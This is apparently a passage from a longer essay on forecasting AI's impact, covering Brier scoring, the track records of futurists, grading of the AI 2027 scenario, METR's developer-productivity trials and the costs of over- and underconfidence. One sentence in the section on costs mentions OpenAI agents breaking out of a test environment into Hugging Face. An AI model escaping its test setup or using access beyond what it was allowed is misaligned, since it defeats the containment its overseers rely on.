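The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster says 99 per cent and another says 70. If the event happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.09, so the bolder forecaster does better by about 0.09. If it doesn't, they score 0.9801 and 0.49, so the bolder forecaster does worse by about 0.49. The bolder forecaster therefore has to be right more than five times for every miss to get the better average score, which means the true chance must be above 84.5 per cent. That threshold is halfway between 70 and 99 because the forecast nearer the true chance gets the better score on average.

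The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Someone who gives AI a 1 per cent chance of matching the industrial revolution by 2040 will on average score better than someone who gives it 30 per cent only if the true chance is below 15.5 per cent.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Some rules that sound fair reward exaggeration instead. If judges measured the gap between forecast and result without squaring it, someone who believed 70 per cent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Other proper rules are harsher than Brier's. Under the logarithmic rule, which some forecasting sites use, a forecaster who says 99 per cent does better on average than one who says 70 per cent only if the true chance is above about 91 per cent. Under the same rule, anyone who gives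 zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, however it is scored, because events that truly have a 70 per cent chance still fail to happen three times in ten. AI's place in history will be a single outcome, and we may not know it for a century. The best available check on forecasts about AI is how accurate people's other forecasts about technology have been.

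### Three famous mistakes

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". In 1985 they still were not. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". Households still pay by the unit, even in France, where nuclear stations supply most of the electricity.

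Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago nine years later.

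Within 21 years, two eminent people were badly wrong about atomic energy, Rutherford by underestimating it and Strauss by overestimating it. Neither gave a probability, though, and both remarks look less foolish in context. Rutherford was judging the methods of 1933, which used far more energy than they released. Historians dispute whether Strauss meant ordinary nuclear power or fusion, which no power station yet uses.

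Quotations like these can't show how often forecasts fail, because writers pick them for having failed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that believers in long-range forecasting list a few prescient predictions, while skeptics list a few disastrous ones. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would supply enough examples for either list. If they made a thousand predictions with 95 per cent confidence, about fifty would be wrong.

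### Scoring the whole list

Muehlhauser looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, it is unclear whether a chess program would count towards a 1964 forecast of high-IQ machines by 2000. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check (the true figure was about 370). The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Hardly anyone had recorded what a simple method, such as extending the trend, would have predicted at the time, so it is hard to tell impressive forecasts from easy ones.

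One of the few usable lists of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate the list, and they judged about 45 of the forecasts accurate. The four best-rated forecasts, which included the widespread use of computers in business, all concerned electronics, satellites or lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

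Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected nearly all the innovations to happen, or only that they thought nearly all had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have bet at odds between one to five and five to one. They therefore gave some of these a chance as high as 83 per cent, and must have thought the hundred more likely innovations likelier still. If they gave each of the hundred a 92.5 per cent chance, their average Brier score was about 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50 per cent.

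In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted to test people who hadn't been picked for being right or wrong. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction, and had a research group called Arb score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their published non-fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and its hit rates exclude unclear cases.

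| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on telephone screens. He wrongly expected more and more ground traffic to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks getting about half of such specific predictions right is respectable for people who were mostly guessing.

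The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of professional futurists. He considers their overall record quite bad and disputes Karnofsky's conclusion, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post about his work. Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3 per cent, and thinks Kaku relied on assuming that computers, biotechnology and quantum physics would solve every problem.

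This disagreement is partly about whom they scored and probably also about how strictly they scored them. For example, Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb's scorers marked this wrong because they took him to mean trips for ordinary people, though the first satellite flew only eight years later.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. Karnofsky reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil got about half of his 1999 predictions for 2009 right, but that his false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

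These hit rates don't measure overconfidence, because Karnofsky deliberately didn't ask Arb to record how sure the writers were. A 45 per cent hit rate shows overconfidence only if the writers claimed to be more than 45 per cent sure. Karnofsky concludes that past forecasters were often overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. That seems fair, and it suggests taking a thoughtful person's bold, detailed forecast about AI seriously while giving it a probability well below 90 per cent.

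### Forecasts of recent AI progress

Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil mostly expected too much, but recent forecasters have often underestimated AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from a 2022 contest with 169 participants, with answers known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

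In late 2025 the LEAP panel predicted how well AI models would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

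A reader's comment makes the experts' error look smaller. The test had only 15 problems in this category, so 14 per cent is about two problems and 33 per cent is five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI had solved. The experts were still four years off, but a single problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

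Forecasters also made mistakes in the other direction. In a survey about AI in 2025, participants expected the best model to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, but it scored 81. But they predicted only about half of what AI companies would earn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that forecasters overshot, but suggests that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of it. People can expect fast progress on tests and still doubt that the tests measure progress towards AGI.

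The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included enough numerical predictions for its creators to grade it later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was helping when they wrote the scenario.

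The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged across categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. On time horizons, progress ran at 104 per cent of the pace of one trajectory from the group's model and 66 per cent of the pace of another, which the group had published with an error.

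Flaws in the test may explain one of the scenario's larger misses. The scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those, or about 16 per cent of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. If no sound solution could pass those checks, a model couldn't legitimately have scored more than about 84 per cent.

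The scenario's numbers for 2026 are also mixed so far. It put the leading AI company at $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) suggests that one company had passed the revenue figure by the end of July, but no AI developer was close to the valuation. A trajectory from the same group's model also projected that AI would complete three-week software tasks 80 per cent of the time by December. The best model that METR had measured by May managed tasks of about three hours, so task length would have to double more than five times in seven months.

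The scenario had no probability attached, so none of this shows whether it was overconfident. In it, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would move the change to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A delay of a year or two gives little support to the view that the scenario was absurd.

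### Why claims drift towards the extremes

In public argument, being right once can matter more than being well calibrated. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 99 per cent has a worse expected Brier score than one who says 70 per cent (0.29 against 0.21, where lower is better), but has a 70 per cent chance of getting the better score on that single question. Someone who mainly wants to be remembered for predicting AI's impact, or for recognising that it was overhyped, therefore has an incentive to exaggerate. A long series of scored questions would reveal the overconfidence, but most public figures never face one.

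Companies that sell a technology have money at stake as well as reputation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes "AI washing", in which companies use the AI label even though AI is marginal to their business. Kebande (2026) argues in *The End of AI Exponentiation* that investors often value AI companies for their expected lead in AGI as well as for their current earnings. If so, a company can attract investment by raising expectations. Kebande offers no data of his own, but the argument is plausible for any company whose profits are mostly in the future.

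Critics have incentives too, though usually smaller ones. A writer known for doubting AI has readers who want more doubt, and someone who predicts a crash every year gets credit when one comes. Sceptics also rarely have to name a date, so an economist's claim that AI will disappoint "in the long run" is as hard to refute as a chief executive's claim that it will eventually matter more than fire.

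Even honest, well-calibrated forecasters can leave the public with an extreme picture, because journalists and readers choose which forecasts to repeat. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe makes a better story than a 60 per cent chance of moderate growth, and headlines tend to omit the 5 per cent. Speakers also drop their own qualifiers, as Pichai did when he recalled his claim without its "probably". Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts may be too cautious, but anyone who follows only the company leaders would get a poor idea of what experts think.

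### Developers who felt faster

People can also be sincerely wrong about what AI is doing for them today. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on the same large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

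The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google in which AI made 96 engineers about 21 per cent faster on one complex task, though with a wide margin of error. So the slowdown may not apply to most programmers. The gap between the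 programmers' perceived and measured speed is harder to dismiss, because both came from the same people doing the same work.

METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower for the returning programmers and from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower for the new ones.

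METR doesn't trust these numbers because the experiment missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, though a cut in the rate from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged them from taking part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

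*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. This fits METR's explanation and suggests that programmers can tell roughly which tasks AI will help with, even if they misjudge how much.

In a later survey, which METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. An early look at what people had produced suggested that the highest estimates were too high. Because the survey asked about value rather than speed, its results and those of the trials could both be accurate,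 but the first trial gives good reason not to take such answers at face value.

It is easy for enthusiasts to ignore the trial and for sceptics to misuse it. Becker and colleagues warned that their result didn't show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in the same one. Someone who still cites the 19 per cent slowdown as a fact about AI in general is generalising from 16 programmers using tools from early 2025.

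### What overconfidence costs

If people expect too much of AI, the most visible result would be wasted investment. As of the spring, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned combined capital spending of $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In a study of hype early in 2025, the Centre for Future Generations had expected them to spend upwards of $250 billion that year, which proved too low. Valuations have also climbed. According to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March and by September was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

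As a rough check, if the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the $725 billion would have to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. Next year's spending would need its own return. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of a little over $100 billion in the summer, before costs. This comparison overstates the gap in some ways, since buildings last longer than chips, some of the money has nothing to do with AI, and the four companies also use AI in their own products. Revenue is also growing very quickly, but the investment makes sense only if that growth continues. If it doesn't, investors will be left with chips that age much faster than railway tracks or telephone cables.

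Misdirected training could do as much harm as misdirected money. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have too few, and training more would take many years.

Overestimating a rival can start or speed up a race. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, but the United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. Kebande argues that predictions of imminent AGI push companies to hurry in the same way. The evidence for this is mixed, because some who expect the most from AI, such as Amodei, have also called for a slower pace.

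The clearest evidence that emergency policy can do harm comes from outside AI. In 1976, after a soldier at an American army base died of swine flu, President Gerald Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. Health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign when some recipients developed a rare nerve disorder. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg blamed, among other things, specialists' overconfidence in theories based on little evidence and a failure to plan for changing course. Preparing for a pandemic was sensible, but officials could have made the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread before giving it to everyone.

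AI researchers have already lost funding once after promising too much. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised, and British funding for the field shrank to a few universities. Researchers would have lost some support for poor results alone, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from forecasts like Simon's.

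Critics often complain that talk of superintelligence distracts people from harms AI is causing now, such as fraud or biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is decent evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether legislators with limited time or funders with limited budgets neglect one problem for the other.

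People who underestimate a technology leave themselves less time to prepare for it. Whoever set up the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face had underestimated either the agents or the ways out of the test environment. Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, governments would have to do much of their preparation in a very short time, or AGI would arrive before they were ready.

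Sarma and colleagues add that plans made for difficult scenarios are often useful in easier ones. This is a good reason to lean towards preparing, but only when the preparations need few resources or are easy to reverse. It supports testing models and drafting contingency plans, but it wouldn't have justified closing radiology courses.

### The form of a responsible claim

A claim about AI's importance is easier to check and harder to exaggerate if it names a measure, a date, a condition, a probability, and what would change the speaker's mind. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it should have been more precise and included milestones along the way. The paper so defines powerful AI closely enough to test, works out what would have to happen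 first, and puts the chance at about 6 per cent. The Brier score for this forecast, where lower is better, will be 0.0036 if powerful AI in that sense doesn't arrive in time and 0.88 if it does.

The claim that "AI will be the most important technology ever" could be made specific in the same way. An enthusiast might say, "If there is no major war and no worldwide halt to AI development, there is a 25 per cent chance that American income per person in 2045 will be at least double what 2 per cent annual growth from 2025 would have produced." That would require growth of about 5.6 per cent a year, far faster than in the age of electricity. The forecast covers only income, so anyone who cares more about health or danger would need other measures as well. A sceptic might say, on the same condition, "There is a 90 per cent chance that income per person will grow by less than 2.5 per cent a year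 on average until 2035."

One person could believe both statements, even though they sound opposed. That person gives faster growth before 2035 only a 10 per cent chance, so at least 15 of the 25 percentage points must come from futures in which growth stays slow until then. In those futures, income would have to grow by nearly 9 per cent a year or more over the following decade. Some people may find that believable, and others will realise they have to change one of the two numbers. Nobody could have noticed this tension if the claims had been "AI will change everything" and "not any time soon".

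A forecast should already reflect how the forecaster expects to revise it. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Suppose the enthusiast sees a one in four chance of this happening within three years, and would raise the 25 per cent forecast to 55 per cent if it did. To be consistent, the enthusiast has to lower the forecast to 15 per cent if it doesn't, because a quarter of 55 plus three quarters of 15 is 25. Someone who would raise the forecast in the first case but not lower it in the second should already have a higher forecast. Likewise, a forecaster who has moved the date of AGI forward every year and expects to do so again should move it further now.
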